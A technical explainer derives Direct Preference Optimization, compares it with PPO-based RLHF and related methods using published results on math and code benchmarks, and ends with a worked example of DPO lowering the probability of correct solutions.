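# Direct Preference Optimization and Noise-Contrastive Alignment for Mathematical Reasoning

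## How DPO replaces the reward model with a loss on pairs of solutions

Direct Preference Optimization (DPO) trains a language model on pairs of answers to the same question, making the better answer more probable relative to the worse one. *Direct Preference Optimization* (Rafailov, Sharma et al., 2023) introduced the method as a simpler substitute for reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which developers had been using to turn raw language models into usable assistants. Its experiments covered film reviews, summaries of forum posts and single-turn dialogue, with models of up to six billion parameters.

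Mathematics suits DPO in one respect, which is that a short program can decide which of two solutions is better by comparing their final answers with the known one, without a human judge. Since 2024, researchers have reported effects on accuracy ranging from clear harm to large gains. They have also proposed other losses for the same data. In *Noise Contrastive Alignment of Language Models with Explicit Rewards* (2024), Chen, He and colleagues proposed noise-contrastive alignment (NCA), which scores each solution separately, whereas DPO compares two. Much of the disagreement is about what the DPO loss leaves unconstrained, so the derivation is worth following in full.

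### The probability of a whole solution

A language model produces text one token at a time, a token being a word or a piece of one. At each position it computes a probability for every token in its vocabulary, given the text so far. The probability of a whole solution $y$ to a problem $x$ is the product of the probabilities of its tokens, and its logarithm is therefore a sum:

$$\log \pi_\theta(y \mid x) = \sum_{t=1}^{|y|} \log \pi_\theta(y_t \mid x, y_{<t}).$$

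Here $\pi_\theta$ is the model, $\theta$ stands for its parameters (the numbers that training adjusts), and $y_{<t}$ is everything in the solution before token $t$. A solution of 100 tokens, each with a probability of about 0.61, has a log-probability of about −50, which corresponds to a probability of roughly 2 in 10²². Even a good solution can have a probability this small, because the same correct argument can be written in a great many ways and each has only a small share of the total probability. The important quantity in training is the change in log-probability.

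Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) raises it directly. In *A Survey on Large Language Models for Mathematical Reasoning*, Wang, Liu and colleagues (2025) write the SFT objective as this sum, added up over a dataset of prompts and desired outputs. Training changes $\theta$ to make the total larger, so the model learns to imitate the solutions in the dataset. SFT has to leave out wrong solutions, even though they may hold information about where a model tends to make mistakes.

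### RLHF in two stages

RLHF does use the worse answers. It usually starts from a model that has already gone through SFT, and then has two stages.

In the first, developers sample two answers to the same prompt and ask a person which is better. Call the preferred one $y_w$, the chosen answer, and the other $y_l$, the rejected one. To turn such choices into numbers, developers assume that every answer has some hidden reward $r^*(x, y)$ and that people tend to pick the answer with the higher one. The usual form of this assumption is the Bradley-Terry model, which goes back to a 1952 statistics paper on paired comparisons:

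$$p^*(y_1 \succ y_2 \mid x) = \frac{e^{r^*(x,y_1)}}{e^{r^*(x,y_1)} + e^{r^*(x,y_2)}} = \sigma\big(r^*(x,y_1) - r^*(x,y_2)\big),$$

where $\sigma(z) = 1/(1+e^{-z})$ is the logistic function. If the two rewards are equal, each answer wins half the time. If they differ by 1, the better answer wins 73% of the time, and if they differ by 3, 95%. Only the difference counts: adding the same amount to both rewards changes nothing, and the whole trick of DPO depends on this. Developers then train a separate network, the reward model $r_\phi$, to fit the recorded choices by minimising $-\log \sigma(r_\phi(x,y_w) - r_\phi(x,y_l))$ over the dataset.

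The second stage trains the language model to produce answers that score well on the reward model without straying too far from where it began:

$$\max_{\theta}\; \mathbb{E}_{x \sim \mathcal{D}}\Big[\,\mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi_\theta}\, r_\phi(x,y) \;-\; \beta\, \mathbb{D}_{\mathrm{KL}}[\pi_\theta \,\|\, \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}]\Big].$$

The reference model $\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}$ is a frozen copy of the SFT model. The second term is the Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence, the average of $\log(\pi_\theta/\pi_{\mathrm{ref}})$ over answers that the trained model generates. It is zero when the two models agree and grows as they diverge, and the positive number $\beta$ sets its weight. Rafailov and colleagues give two reasons for this penalty: the reward model is accurate only on text similar to its training data, and without the penalty the language model can collapse onto a few high-scoring answers.

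Picking a token is a discrete choice, so ordinary backpropagation cannot pass gradients through it. Developers therefore used reinforcement learning, most often Proximal Policy Optimization (PPO), which needs fresh samples from the model throughout training.

### From the objective to the loss

DPO starts from the same objective and solves it on paper. For a single problem $x$ and any reward function $r$, writing out the KL term gives

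$$\max_{\pi}\; \mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi}\left[r(x,y) - \beta \log \frac{\pi(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y \mid x)}\right],$$

and dividing by $-\beta$ turns the maximisation into a minimisation:

$$\min_{\pi}\; \mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi}\left[\log \frac{\pi(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y \mid x)} - \frac{1}{\beta} r(x,y)\right].$$

Now define a new distribution that absorbs the reward:

$$\pi^*(y \mid x) = \frac{1}{Z(x)}\, \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y \mid x)\, \exp\!\left(\tfrac{1}{\beta} r(x,y)\right), \qquad Z(x) = \sum_y \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y \mid x)\, \exp\!\left(\tfrac{1}{\beta} r(x,y)\right).$$

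The normalising constant $Z(x)$ makes the probabilities add up to one. With this definition, the quantity to minimise becomes $\mathbb{D}_{\mathrm{KL}}[\pi \,\|\, \pi^*] - \log Z(x)$. The second term does not depend on $\pi$, so only the KL divergence matters for the minimisation. It is never negative and equals zero only when the two distributions are identical, so the best model is $\pi^*$.

The optimal model's probability for each solution is the reference model's probability multiplied by $e^{r/\beta}$, then rescaled so that the probabilities sum to 1. Suppose a correct solution earns a reward of 1 and a wrong one 0, and the reference model solves a given problem in 20% of attempts. With $\beta = 1$, the optimal model solves it 40% of the time. With $\beta = 0.1$, the multiplier for correct solutions is $e^{10}$, about 22,000, and the optimal model almost never fails. In both cases, the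 correct solutions keep the same probabilities relative to one another, and any solution with zero probability under the reference model still has zero.

Nobody can compute $\pi^*$ this way for a real language model, because $Z(x)$ is a sum over every possible text. Rafailov and colleagues get around the obstacle by running the formula backwards. Taking logarithms and solving for the reward gives

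$$r(x,y) = \beta \log \frac{\pi^*(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y \mid x)} + \beta \log Z(x).$$

The intractable term is still present, but it depends only on the problem. Both members of a pair answer the same problem, so when this expression goes into the Bradley-Terry model, which contains only the difference of two rewards, $\beta \log Z(x)$ appears once with a plus and once with a minus and cancels:

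$$p^*(y_w \succ y_l \mid x) = \sigma\!\left(\beta \log \frac{\pi^*(y_w \mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_w \mid x)} - \beta \log \frac{\pi^*(y_l \mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_l \mid x)}\right).$$

The last step is to put the model in training, $\pi_\theta$, in the place of the unknown $\pi^*$, and to choose $\theta$ so that the recorded preferences become as probable as possible. Two names make the result easier to handle. The implicit reward of an answer is $\hat r_\theta(x,y) = \beta \log\big(\pi_\theta(y \mid x)/\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y \mid x)\big)$, and the margin $m$ is the implicit reward of the chosen answer minus that of the rejected one. With the terms of each model grouped together, the margin is

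$$m = \beta\left[\log \frac{\pi_\theta(y_w \mid x)}{\pi_\theta(y_l \mid x)} - \log \frac{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_w \mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_l \mid x)}\right],$$

and the DPO loss is the average of $-\log \sigma(m)$ over all the pairs in the dataset:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{DPO}} = \mathbb{E}_{\mathcal{D}}\big[-\log \sigma(m)\big].$$

The DPO loss has the same form as the loss for the reward model in RLHF, except that it computes the reward from the language model's own probabilities. DPO therefore needs neither a separate reward model nor reinforcement learning.

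In theory, a reward of this form is as general as a separate reward model. Two reward functions that differ by a term that depends only on the problem lead to the same preferences and the same optimal model, so comparison data can't distinguish them. Rafailov and colleagues prove that every family of equivalent reward functions contains exactly one member of the implicit form, provided that the reference model gives every answer positive probability.

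The equivalence with RLHF, however, holds at the optimum for a model flexible enough to represent $\pi^*$, and it assumes that preferences follow the Bradley-Terry model. Real training runs for a limited number of steps on a fixed set of pairs. The Bradley-Terry assumption also fits mathematics badly, because a program that checks answers never ranks a wrong one above a right one, whereas people sometimes prefer the worse of two summaries. A win probability of exactly one requires an infinite difference in reward, so on such pairs the loss has no minimum at any finite margin and keeps falling, ever more slowly, as the margin grows. The learning rate and the number of steps then provide much of the restraint that $\beta$ provides in the theory.

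### The gradient and the role of beta

The derivative of $-\log \sigma(m)$ with respect to $m$ is $-\sigma(-m)$, and the reference model is frozen, so its terms vanish from the gradient:

$$\nabla_\theta \mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{DPO}} = -\beta\, \mathbb{E}\big[\sigma(-m)\,(g_w - g_l)\big],$$

where $g_w$ is the gradient of the chosen answer's log-probability under the model in training, and $g_l$ is the gradient of the rejected answer's.

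Training steps go against the gradient, so the first term in the inner bracket is an SFT step on the chosen answer, and the second is the same step in reverse on the rejected one. The factor $\sigma(-m)$ weights the pair. It equals 0.5 at the start, when the trained model and the reference model are the same. It approaches 1 when the rejected answer's implicit reward is far above the chosen answer's, and 0 when it is far below.

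The weight matters because a log-probability has no lower limit, so a method that pushed the rejected answer down with constant force would keep lowering its log-probability indefinitely. Rafailov and colleagues tried a similar baseline called unlikelihood training, which raises the log-probability of the chosen answer and lowers that of the rejected one without this weight. The resulting model wrote the word "when" repeatedly when asked to summarise forum posts.

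In the RLHF objective, $\beta$ sets the strength of the penalty for drifting from the reference model. In the DPO loss, it multiplies the difference between the two log-ratios to give the margin. To reach a margin of 0.5, the log-ratios must differ by 5 if $\beta$ is 0.1, but only by 1 if $\beta$ is 0.5. A smaller $\beta$ therefore lets the model move further from the reference before the weight on a pair fades. Rafailov and colleagues used a default $\beta$ of 0.1, with a batch size of 64 and a learning rate of $10^{-6}$, but raised $\beta$ to 0.5 for summarisation. In the film-review experiment, they tried values from 0.05 to 5.

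A worked example, with $\beta = 0.1$:

| Solution | Log-probability before training | Log-probability after | Change | Implicit reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chosen | −50 | −48 | +2 | 0.2 |
| Rejected | −52 | −55 | −3 | −0.3 |

Before training, both implicit rewards are zero, so the margin is zero and the loss is $-\log 0.5 = 0.693$. After training, the margin is 0.2 − (−0.3) = 0.5. Since $\sigma(0.5)$ is 0.622, the loss falls to 0.474 and the weight on the pair falls from 0.5 to 0.378. The chosen solution is now about seven times as probable as before, and the rejected one about a twentieth as probable. Over 100 tokens, the chosen solution's rise of 2 in log-probability is 0.02 per token, so each token becomes only about 2% more probable on average.

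The loss measures each solution against its own starting log-probability, so it does not matter that the chosen solution was more probable to begin with. Only the difference between the two changes affects the loss. If both solutions had become less probable, with the chosen one falling to −53 and the rejected one to −60, the margin would still be 0.5 and the loss 0.474.

Computing the loss takes four log-probabilities per pair, two from the model in training and two from the reference model. The original form of DPO is an offline method. Its pairs are fixed before training starts, so the model does not need to generate any text during training.

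### Making pairs with an answer checker

In mathematics, checking the final answer can replace the human judge. This labelling method is older than DPO. Cobbe, Kosaraju and colleagues (2021), in *Training Verifiers to Solve Math Word Problems*, fine-tuned a model of OpenAI's GPT-3 family on school problems, sampled 100 solutions to each training problem, and marked a solution correct if its final answer was correct. They used the labels to train a verifier, a network that scores candidate solutions so that the highest-scoring one can be selected as the answer. DPO uses the same labels to form pairs, with a correct solution as the chosen member and an incorrect solution to the same problem as the rejected one.

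The dataset builder samples $n$ solutions to each problem with enough randomness that they differ, extracts the final answers, runs the answer checker, and pairs correct solutions with incorrect ones. If $k$ solutions are correct, there are $k(n-k)$ possible pairs, and the builder may keep all or only a few of them. A problem whose solutions are all correct or all incorrect yields no pairs, so it drops out of the dataset.

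This last rule affects which problems end up in the training data. If a model solves a problem with probability $p$ on each attempt, the chance that $n$ attempts yield at least one pair is $1 - p^n - (1-p)^n$. With eight attempts, that is 99% for a problem the model solves half the time, 34% for one it solves 95% of the time, and 8% for one it solves 1% of the time. The dataset therefore fills up with problems that are moderately difficult for that particular model. More sampling adds some of the hard problems back. With 100 attempts, the 8% becomes 63%. Variety among the samples also matters. Cobbe and colleagues stopped fine-tuning their generator after two passes over the data because its solutions became less diverse after that.

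Pairing also discards data. Chen and colleagues report that when answers have numerical scores, dataset builders usually pair the best answer with a random one of the others, then discard the remaining answers and all the scores. Solutions labeled only right or wrong have no such scores to lose, but if a builder keeps a single pair from a problem with one right solution and seven wrong ones, six solutions still go unused.

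The derivation treats the reference model as the source of the solutions, which is accurate when the model generates its own pairs. For pairs from elsewhere, Rafailov and colleagues recommend first fine-tuning on the chosen solutions and using the result as the reference model, which narrows the mismatch between the reference model and the actual source of the pairs.

An answer checker assigns one label to a whole solution, however long. A failed attempt on the *MATH 500* page of the evaluation company Vals AI shows how coarse that label can be. The model had to compute 1/cos² 10° + 1/sin² 20° + 1/sin² 40°. It correctly rewrote the sum as 3 + cot² 20° + cot² 40° + cot² 80° and estimated the three squares at about 7.547, 1.420 and 0.031. But it added them up to 8 instead of 9, so it answered 11 instead of 12. If this solution were the rejected one in a DPO pair, training would push against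 every token in it, including the correct trigonometry. The push would cancel only over any opening text that the chosen solution shares word for word.

The opposite error is a right answer reached by bad reasoning. Cobbe and colleagues had already noted that their labels marked such solutions as correct. In *Right Is Not Enough*, Guo, Yang and colleagues (2025) collected solutions to 146 olympiad-type problems with definite answers from two strong open models of the time, DeepSeek-R1 and QwQ-32B, and had mathematics graduate students check the reasoning step by step. The final answer was right for 117 of the problems, or 80.1%. The reasoning was sound in only 58, so about half of the solutions that an answer checker would have passed were flawed. On problems from the International Mathematical Olympiad, the models got 13 answers right, but the graders accepted the reasoning for none of them.

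These figures probably overstate the problem for ordinary training data. Olympiad solutions are hard to justify properly, and the answers can be easier to guess from a few small cases, which is one of the error types the graders recorded. The grading was also strict, since a single unjustified step made a solution unsound. Two-step arithmetic leaves much less room for reaching the right number through faulty reasoning. Still, the harder the problems, the weaker the evidence that a "chosen" solution is correct beyond its final answer.

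A more expensive remedy is to judge the steps themselves. For *Let's Verify Step by Step*, Lightman, Kosaraju and colleagues (2023) gathered 800,000 human labels on individual steps and found that feedback on steps produced clearly more reliable models than feedback on final answers alone. Most work on DPO in mathematics relies on an answer checker instead, because it costs next to nothing by comparison.

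Checkers also make mistakes. The same number can appear as a fraction, a decimal or an unsimplified root, so a crude comparison will reject correct solutions. For its MATH 500 test, Vals AI replaced the original answer-matching code with the grader that came with Lightman and colleagues' data, which handled differences in format much better. Answer keys also contain errors, though Cobbe and colleagues estimated that fewer than 2% of their problems had a serious one.

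### The benchmarks

Four sets of problems recur in the experiments. GSM8K, which Cobbe and colleagues built, has 8,500 grade-school word problems, about 1,000 of them for testing, that take two to eight steps of basic arithmetic. *Sanity Checks for Long-Form Hallucination Detection* (2026) describes MATH as 12,500 competition problems in seven subjects and at five levels of difficulty, each with a worked solution. MATH-500 is a subset of 500 MATH test problems from Lightman and colleagues' work; according to *Principled Thoughts for Latent Recursive LLM Systems* (2026), they drew it uniformly at random. The American Invitational Mathematics Examination (AIME) is a contest for strong high-school students that the Mathematical Association of America sets each year as two papers of 15 problems. Every AIME answer is an integer from 0 to 999, so, as *USA* (2026) points out, exact matching is enough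 to grade it.

Researchers usually report pass@1, the share of problems a model solves in one attempt. Some also report pass@k, the share it solves at least once in $k$ attempts.

The best current models score close to the maximum on all four tests. *Evaluating Model Capabilities After Benchmark Saturation* (2026) defines a benchmark as saturated when differences in its scores can no longer separate models of different ability. *MathArena* (2025), a study of models on recent competitions, already described GSM8K and MATH as largely saturated and AIME 2024 as close to it. Vals AI has since retired its versions of two of the tests. Its last top scores were 96.4% on MATH 500, in January 2026, and 98.1% on *AIME*, which combined the 2024 and 2025 papers, in April 2026. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 also reached 97% on the newer AIME 2026, according to *Beyond Benchmarks* (2026), the follow-up to *MathArena*.

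Small differences between scores this high mean little. Artificial Analysis' *MATH-500 Benchmark* lists GPT-5 at 99.4% at its high reasoning setting, while Vals AI, which drew its own 500 problems from MATH, lists it at 96.0%. The gap may come partly from the settings and partly from the problems or the grading, and it is larger than the gap between first and tenth place on Vals AI's list.

Saturation at the top matters less when a benchmark is used to judge a training method. *Beyond Benchmarks* names evaluating smaller models and testing new methods as the remaining uses of AIME-style contests, and much of the research on DPO in mathematics concerns models that are small by current standards and score far below the ceiling. The small size of the tests is a bigger problem for this research. A year's AIME has only 30 problems, so each is worth 3.3 percentage points, and the score of a model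 that solves half of them has a statistical error of about 9 points. The error is about 2 points on MATH-500 and about 1.6 on GSM8K. Two models tested on the same problems share part of this error, so comparisons between them are somewhat more precise than these figures suggest. Vals AI ran each model eight times on each AIME paper, which reduces the random variation from sampling answers but cannot make up for the small number of problems.

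## DPO compared with PPO on the same preference data

DPO and RLHF have the same ideal solution, but they may not produce equally good models in practice. In 2024, two groups tested this by training the same language models with DPO and with PPO.

### Models, memory and sampling

For each batch of problems, PPO samples solutions, scores them, and changes the parameters so that high-scoring solutions become more probable. *Efficient RLHF* (2023) lists four networks that this requires: the reward model, the reference model, the actor (the language model in training), and the critic, or value model, which estimates from an unfinished answer how much reward the finished one will earn.

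The critic is there because the reward model scores only finished answers, while PPO needs a signal for every token. PPO charges the KL penalty token by token and adds the reward model's score at the last one:

$$r_t = -\beta \log \frac{\pi_\theta(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})} + \mathbb{1}[t = |y|]\; r_\phi(x,y).$$

In its simplest form, the advantage of a token is the reward that followed it minus the reward that the critic $V$ expected at that point:

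$$A_t = \sum_{t' \ge t} r_{t'} - V(x, y_{<t}).$$

If the critic predicted a score of 0.3 and the solution scores 1, the advantage is 0.7 (ignoring the penalty), and PPO makes the token more probable. A negative advantage makes it less probable. PPO also limits how much one batch can change the model. Once a token's probability has moved about 20% in the favoured direction since the model sampled it, moving it further doesn't improve the objective.

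DPO needs only the actor and the reference model. *A Technical Survey of Reinforcement Learning Techniques for Large Language Models* (2025) estimates the memory for each set-up by counting 18 bytes per parameter for a network in training and 2 for a frozen one. For a model with 7 billion parameters, DPO takes about 140 GB and PPO about 280 GB. Most of the difference comes from PPO's critic, a second network in training. Because DPO's pairs never change, developers can compute the reference model's log-probabilities once and then unload the model.

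Sampling is an even bigger burden for PPO than memory. *Unpacking DPO and PPO* (Ivison, Wang and colleagues, 2024) reports that generating answers took over 95% of PPO's training time. With a 13-billion-parameter model and about 60,000 examples, DPO took nine hours, while PPO took three days, plus about ten hours beforehand to train the reward model.

PPO is also easier to get wrong. In the same experiments, a second or third pass over the prompts brought no improvement and sometimes made training collapse. Even in a stable three-pass run with the best reward model, accuracy on GSM8K peaked after the first pass and then fell, while scores kept rising on AlpacaEval 2, a chat test on which GPT-4 picks the better answer. The reward model had learned from GPT-4's preferences, so the chat test and the reward measured much the same thing. DPO has no sampling loop to become unstable, but its typical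 risk is that the stored answers differ from the ones the model would write itself.

### The comparison on general preference data

Ivison and colleagues trained Tülu 2 13B, a fine-tuned version of Meta's Llama 2, on each of five preference datasets with both DPO and PPO. DPO trained directly on the preference pairs, while PPO sampled answers to the same prompts and scored them with a reward model fitted to the same pairs. The researchers evaluated the resulting models on eleven benchmarks in six categories. The reasoning score is the average of GSM8K and Big-Bench Hard, a mix of difficult reasoning tasks.

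| Preference data | Reasoning, DPO | Reasoning, PPO | All categories, DPO | All categories, PPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| StackExchange | 47.8 | 47.8 | 56.7 | 57.3 |
| Chatbot Arena 2023 | 50.2 | 49.2 | 54.7 | 55.9 |
| HH-RLHF | 47.6 | 48.6 | 57.8 | 57.9 |
| Nectar | 45.8 | 51.2 | 58.4 | 58.7 |
| UltraFeedback | 50.9 | 52.0 | 61.0 | 62.2 |

Before preference training, the model scored 47.8 on reasoning and 56.8 overall. PPO scored higher overall than DPO on every dataset, by 0.7 points on average. It scored 2.9 points higher in coding, 2.3 higher in safety and 1.3 higher in reasoning, but 2.5 lower in truthfulness. The choice of data mattered more than the choice of algorithm, since DPO trained on UltraFeedback beat PPO trained on any of the other four datasets.

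PPO's advantage in reasoning is less solid than the average suggests, because nearly all of it comes from Nectar, where DPO left the model below its starting point. Without Nectar, the advantage shrinks from 1.3 points to 0.3. Ivison and colleagues put PPO's lead at up to 2.5 points in mathematics and 1.2 in general domains. Their reported GSM8K scores are all multiples of half a point, which suggests a test of 200 problems. With so few problems, a single score has a statistical error of about 3.5 points.

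PPO gained far more in mathematics from a larger reward model and from sampling on mathematical questions, neither of which DPO can use. Tülu 2 solved 46% of the GSM8K problems before preference training and 53% after PPO on UltraFeedback. Replacing the 13-billion-parameter reward model with one of 70 billion raised that to 58%, and sampling on questions from the GSM8K training set raised it to 62%. Outside mathematics, the larger reward model made little difference. With a 70-billion-parameter reward model trained on a broader mixture of data that included some mathematics, PPO reached only 51.5% on GSM8K.

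In a smaller set of runs on Llama 3 8B, PPO's effect on reasoning depended on the reward model. The reasoning score was 58.6 after SFT. It fell to 56.2 with DPO and to 57.0 with PPO when the reward model was the same size as the language model. Only PPO with the 70-billion-parameter reward model improved on SFT, reaching 60.8.

None of these five datasets was built for mathematics. Ivison and colleagues also ran DPO on 6,949 pairs from Lightman and colleagues' data, each with one solution that reached the right answer and one that did not. The reasoning score rose from 47.8 to 49.7, a smaller gain than with UltraFeedback's 60,908 pairs of mostly general answers. Ivison and colleagues reported no PPO run on the Lightman pairs alone, so the experiment does not show how the two algorithms compare on pairs labeled by an answer checker.

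### Code, with test cases as the reward

The closest evidence from 2024 comes from programming. In *Is DPO Superior to PPO for LLM Alignment?*, Xu, Fu and colleagues (2024) trained Code Llama on two sets of competition problems, APPS and CodeContests, in which programs are checked against test cases. They ran no tests on mathematics. For PPO, they gave a reward of 10 to a program that passed every test and 0 otherwise, instead of using a learned reward model.

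On APPS, they compared PPO with iterative DPO, which repeatedly samples new programs, uses the test cases to label them, and trains on the resulting pairs. When all five sampled programs failed, they used a correct solution from the dataset as the chosen one. On CodeContests, they also ran ordinary DPO on correct and incorrect programs from the dataset. The table shows the percentage of problems the 34-billion-parameter model solved.

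| Method | APPS, introductory | APPS, interview | APPS, competition | CodeContests |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SFT | 38.6 | 10.1 | 3.9 | 15.2 |
| DPO | – | – | – | 0.0 |
| Iterative DPO | 34.2 | 9.3 | 3.7 | 3.2 |
| PPO | 44.4 | 18.0 | 9.1 | 22.4 |

On APPS, a problem counts as solved if one of five programs passes. On CodeContests, the model writes 1,000 programs and submits ten that pass the public tests. After one epoch of training on the CodeContests pairs, the DPO model produced meaningless code fragments.

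DPO failed completely here, but the size of PPO's lead depends on tuning and model size. Xu and colleagues' first version of PPO, with a batch size of 64, solved only 18.0% of the introductory APPS problems, well below iterative DPO. Normalising the advantages raised this to 38.1%, a larger batch to 42.3%, and a slowly moving reference model to 44.4%. At 7 billion parameters, PPO did slightly worse than SFT on all three levels of APPS, though still better than iterative DPO.

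### Why the shared optimum does not settle the matter

Xu and colleagues trace DPO's weakness to answers outside its data, and give a minimal example. A reference model gives probability 0.5 to each of two answers, $y_1$ and $y_2$, and none to a third, $y_3$. The dataset holds one pair, in which $y_1$ beats $y_2$. If $a$ and $b$ are the trained model's probabilities for $y_1$ and $y_2$, the DPO loss is

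$$\log\!\left(1 + (b/a)^{\beta}\right),$$

which reaches its minimum whenever $b = 0$, whatever the value of $a$. A model that produces $y_1$ a tenth of the time and the unseen $y_3$ the rest of the time is therefore as good, by this loss, as one that always produces $y_1$. PPO rules out the first model, since the KL penalty becomes infinite for an answer to which the reference model gives no probability.

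The example relies on $y_3$ having a probability of exactly zero, which never happens in real language models. If $y_3$ had even a small probability, a reward model fitted to the same single pair could score it highly, and a perfect optimiser would then make it more likely. The dataset contains nothing about $y_3$ in either case, and the two methods handle such unseen answers differently. PPO samples them, scores them with a reward model that extrapolates from the dataset, and applies the KL penalty to them. DPO applies its loss only to the answers in the dataset, so the probabilities of all other answers change as a side effect.

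Xu and colleagues saw this in a toy problem with eight prompts and eight answers, where DPO raised the probability of one answer outside its data from 0.11 to 0.23. On a safety dataset, they reduced the mismatch in stages. DPO gave 55.4% safe answers when it started from a model trained on unrelated instructions, and 71.8% when it started from a model fine-tuned (SFT) on safe answers from the dataset. Two rounds of iterative DPO, with a reward model labelling new answers, raised this to 99.7%. That matched PPO on safety, but the answers were still far less helpful than PPO's.

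More data of the same kind would not always help. *Why DPO is a Misspecified Estimator and How to Fix It* (2025) constructs a case in which DPO lowers the expected reward even with unlimited preference pairs and exact optimisation, while RLHF with an accurate reward model would raise it. The outcome depends on how often each pair of answers appears in the dataset, but this frequency would not matter if the model could represent the ideal solution.

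DPO and RLHF can also differ when the reference model gives the rejected answer a much higher probability than the chosen one. *Conditional Equivalence of DPO and RLHF* (2026) argues that DPO then optimises only the improvement over the reference model. Suppose the chosen solution starts at a log-probability of −60 and the rejected one at −50, and training moves them to −57 and −52. With $\beta = 0.1$, the margin is 0.5 in favour of the chosen solution, yet the rejected one is still about 150 times as probable. RLHF can produce the same result if the KL penalty is too strong or the reward model is inaccurate, but developers can adjust either.

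### How well the implicit reward generalises

DPO and PPO both have to extrapolate from the preference pairs, so it matters whether DPO's implicit reward or a separately trained reward model does so better. *On the Limited Generalization Capability of the Implicit Reward Model* (Lin, Seto et al., 2024) tested this by measuring how often each gave the preferred answer in a pair the higher score. On new pairs from the training dataset, the two were about equally accurate. On pairs from other datasets, the separate reward model was more accurate in more than 90% of the comparisons, by 3% on average and 7% at most.

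The difference also affected training. Lin and colleagues ran two further rounds of DPO on a small chat model, using one of the two rewards to label the model's new answers. The model's win rate against GPT-4 rose from 10.1% to 13.9% with the separate reward model and to 11.1% with the implicit reward. Their data covered chat, instructions and summaries, but not reasoning tasks.

In *Why is Your Language Model a Poor Implicit Reward Model?*, Razin, Lin and colleagues (2025) offer an explanation and extend the test to mathematics. A separate reward model computes its score from an internal representation of the whole answer, which tends to be similar for answers with similar meanings. The implicit reward is a sum over the answer's specific tokens. Raising the probability of one wording can lower that of another with the same meaning, because the two compete for probability at the same position.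 In a simple experiment on agreeing and disagreeing replies, both kinds of reward were always right on the original wordings. On paraphrases, the separate reward model was still always right, but the implicit reward was right only 2% of the time.

Razin and colleagues trained a separate reward model and an implicit one on pairs of mathematical solutions, and each ranked 97% of new pairs from the same dataset correctly. On a different set of mathematical solutions, the separate model scored 99% and the implicit one 52%, barely better than guessing. But after training on general chat, the implicit model ranked solutions in mathematics and code more accurately, 72% against 62%.

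### When a separate reward model helps

A reward model fitted to a set of preference pairs cannot contain more information about people's preferences than the pairs do. Swamy, Choudhury and colleagues (2025) formalise this in *All Roads Lead to Likelihood*. They prove that RLHF and DPO give the same result, however few pairs there are, if the reward model and the language model can represent the same set of rewards and optimisation is exact. They then investigate why the results differ in practice.

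Their experiments removed one confounder in the 2024 comparisons by using the DPO loss on both sides. The offline version trained a model to summarise forum posts using stored human preferences. The online version sampled 25 summaries per post from the model, ranked them with a reward model trained on the same preferences, and used the best and worst as a new preference pair. The online version still performed clearly better, so the PPO algorithm itself cannot fully explain PPO's advantage. Training the offline version for longer did not close the gap, and nearly tripling the number of prompts for the online version barely improved its results.

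Swamy and colleagues favour an explanation based on the gap between generation and verification. Judging a summary can be simpler than writing one, so a network can learn to judge from fewer examples. Reinforcement learning then only has to search language models that are optimal for some simple judge, while DPO searches all of them. They supported this explanation by finding that a reward model much smaller than the language model picked the best of several summaries almost as well as a reward model the same size as the language model.

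The account also predicts when the advantage of online training should disappear. Writing a two-word summary should be about as easy as judging one, and online training gained only about 1 point on summaries of that length. A second experiment replaced human preferences with ROUGE-L, which scores word overlap with a reference summary. Judging then requires knowing the reference, and anyone who knows it can copy it, so writing is no harder than judging. Online training brought no improvement in this case either.

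Razin and colleagues dispute part of this. They trained an implicit reward to recognise Hamiltonian cycles, which are routes that visit every point of a network once and return to the start. Finding such routes is believed to be much harder than checking them. The implicit reward was 99.3% accurate on new examples, although the underlying model could not generate a single correct route. A language model can therefore learn to judge answers without learning to generate them, so the gap in difficulty between generating and checking cannot explain why implicit rewards are less accurate. They accept that it may still explain why the trained language models differ. Swamy and colleagues' two special cases also fit the explanation based on wording, since two-word summaries leave little room for paraphrase and ROUGE-L rewards exact words.

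### What an answer checker changes

The discussion so far concerns rewards learned from preferences. In mathematics with known answers, the checker that labels DPO's pairs can score PPO's samples directly, as the test cases did for Xu and colleagues. Ivison and colleagues used a 70-billion-parameter reward model to score solutions to GSM8K training problems, but that dataset includes the answers, so a short program could have scored the solutions instead.

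A checker avoids the reward model's errors on unfamiliar wording, though it still accepts solutions that reach the right answer through bad reasoning. Checking fresh samples also provides new information about what the current model gets right and wrong. In Swamy and colleagues' experiments, by contrast, a reward model trained on the old data labeled the new summaries, so the labels added no information about human preferences.

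DPO's memory saving also shrinks. Dropping the reward model from PPO frees only about 14 GB of the 280 GB in the 7-billion-parameter example, but Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO) also drops the critic and instead scores each sampled answer against the average of its group. *A Technical Survey of Reinforcement Learning Techniques for Large Language Models* puts GRPO at about 140 GB, the same as DPO. Unlike DPO, GRPO has to generate several answers to every problem throughout training.

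The two remaining choices are the loss and whether to train on stored or fresh samples, and developers can make them independently. PPO and GRPO are policy-gradient methods, which raise or lower the probability of each sampled solution in proportion to its advantage, while DPO widens the margin between two solutions. DPO can use either stored or fresh samples. In their APPS experiment, Xu and colleagues gave both methods the same test cases but changed the loss and the freshness of the samples together, so the results cannot show which of the two limited iterative DPO's performance. Researchers at Meta varied them separately on mathematics problems in 2025.

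## Smaug: why DPO can make correct solutions less probable

As noted earlier, the DPO loss can fall while both solutions become less probable. Suppose that, with $\beta$ still at 0.1, training moves the pair from the earlier worked example much further down:

| Solution | Log-probability before training | Log-probability after | Change | Implicit reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chosen | −50 | −60 | −10 | −1 |
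| Rejected | −52 | −92 | −40 | −4 |

The margin is −1 − (−4) = 3, and the loss drops from 0.693 to 0.049. The weight on the pair drops from 0.5 to 0.047, so the pair has little further effect on training. Yet the correct solution is now about 22,000 times less probable than before. If the solution is 100 tokens long, the probability of each token has fallen by about 10% on average.

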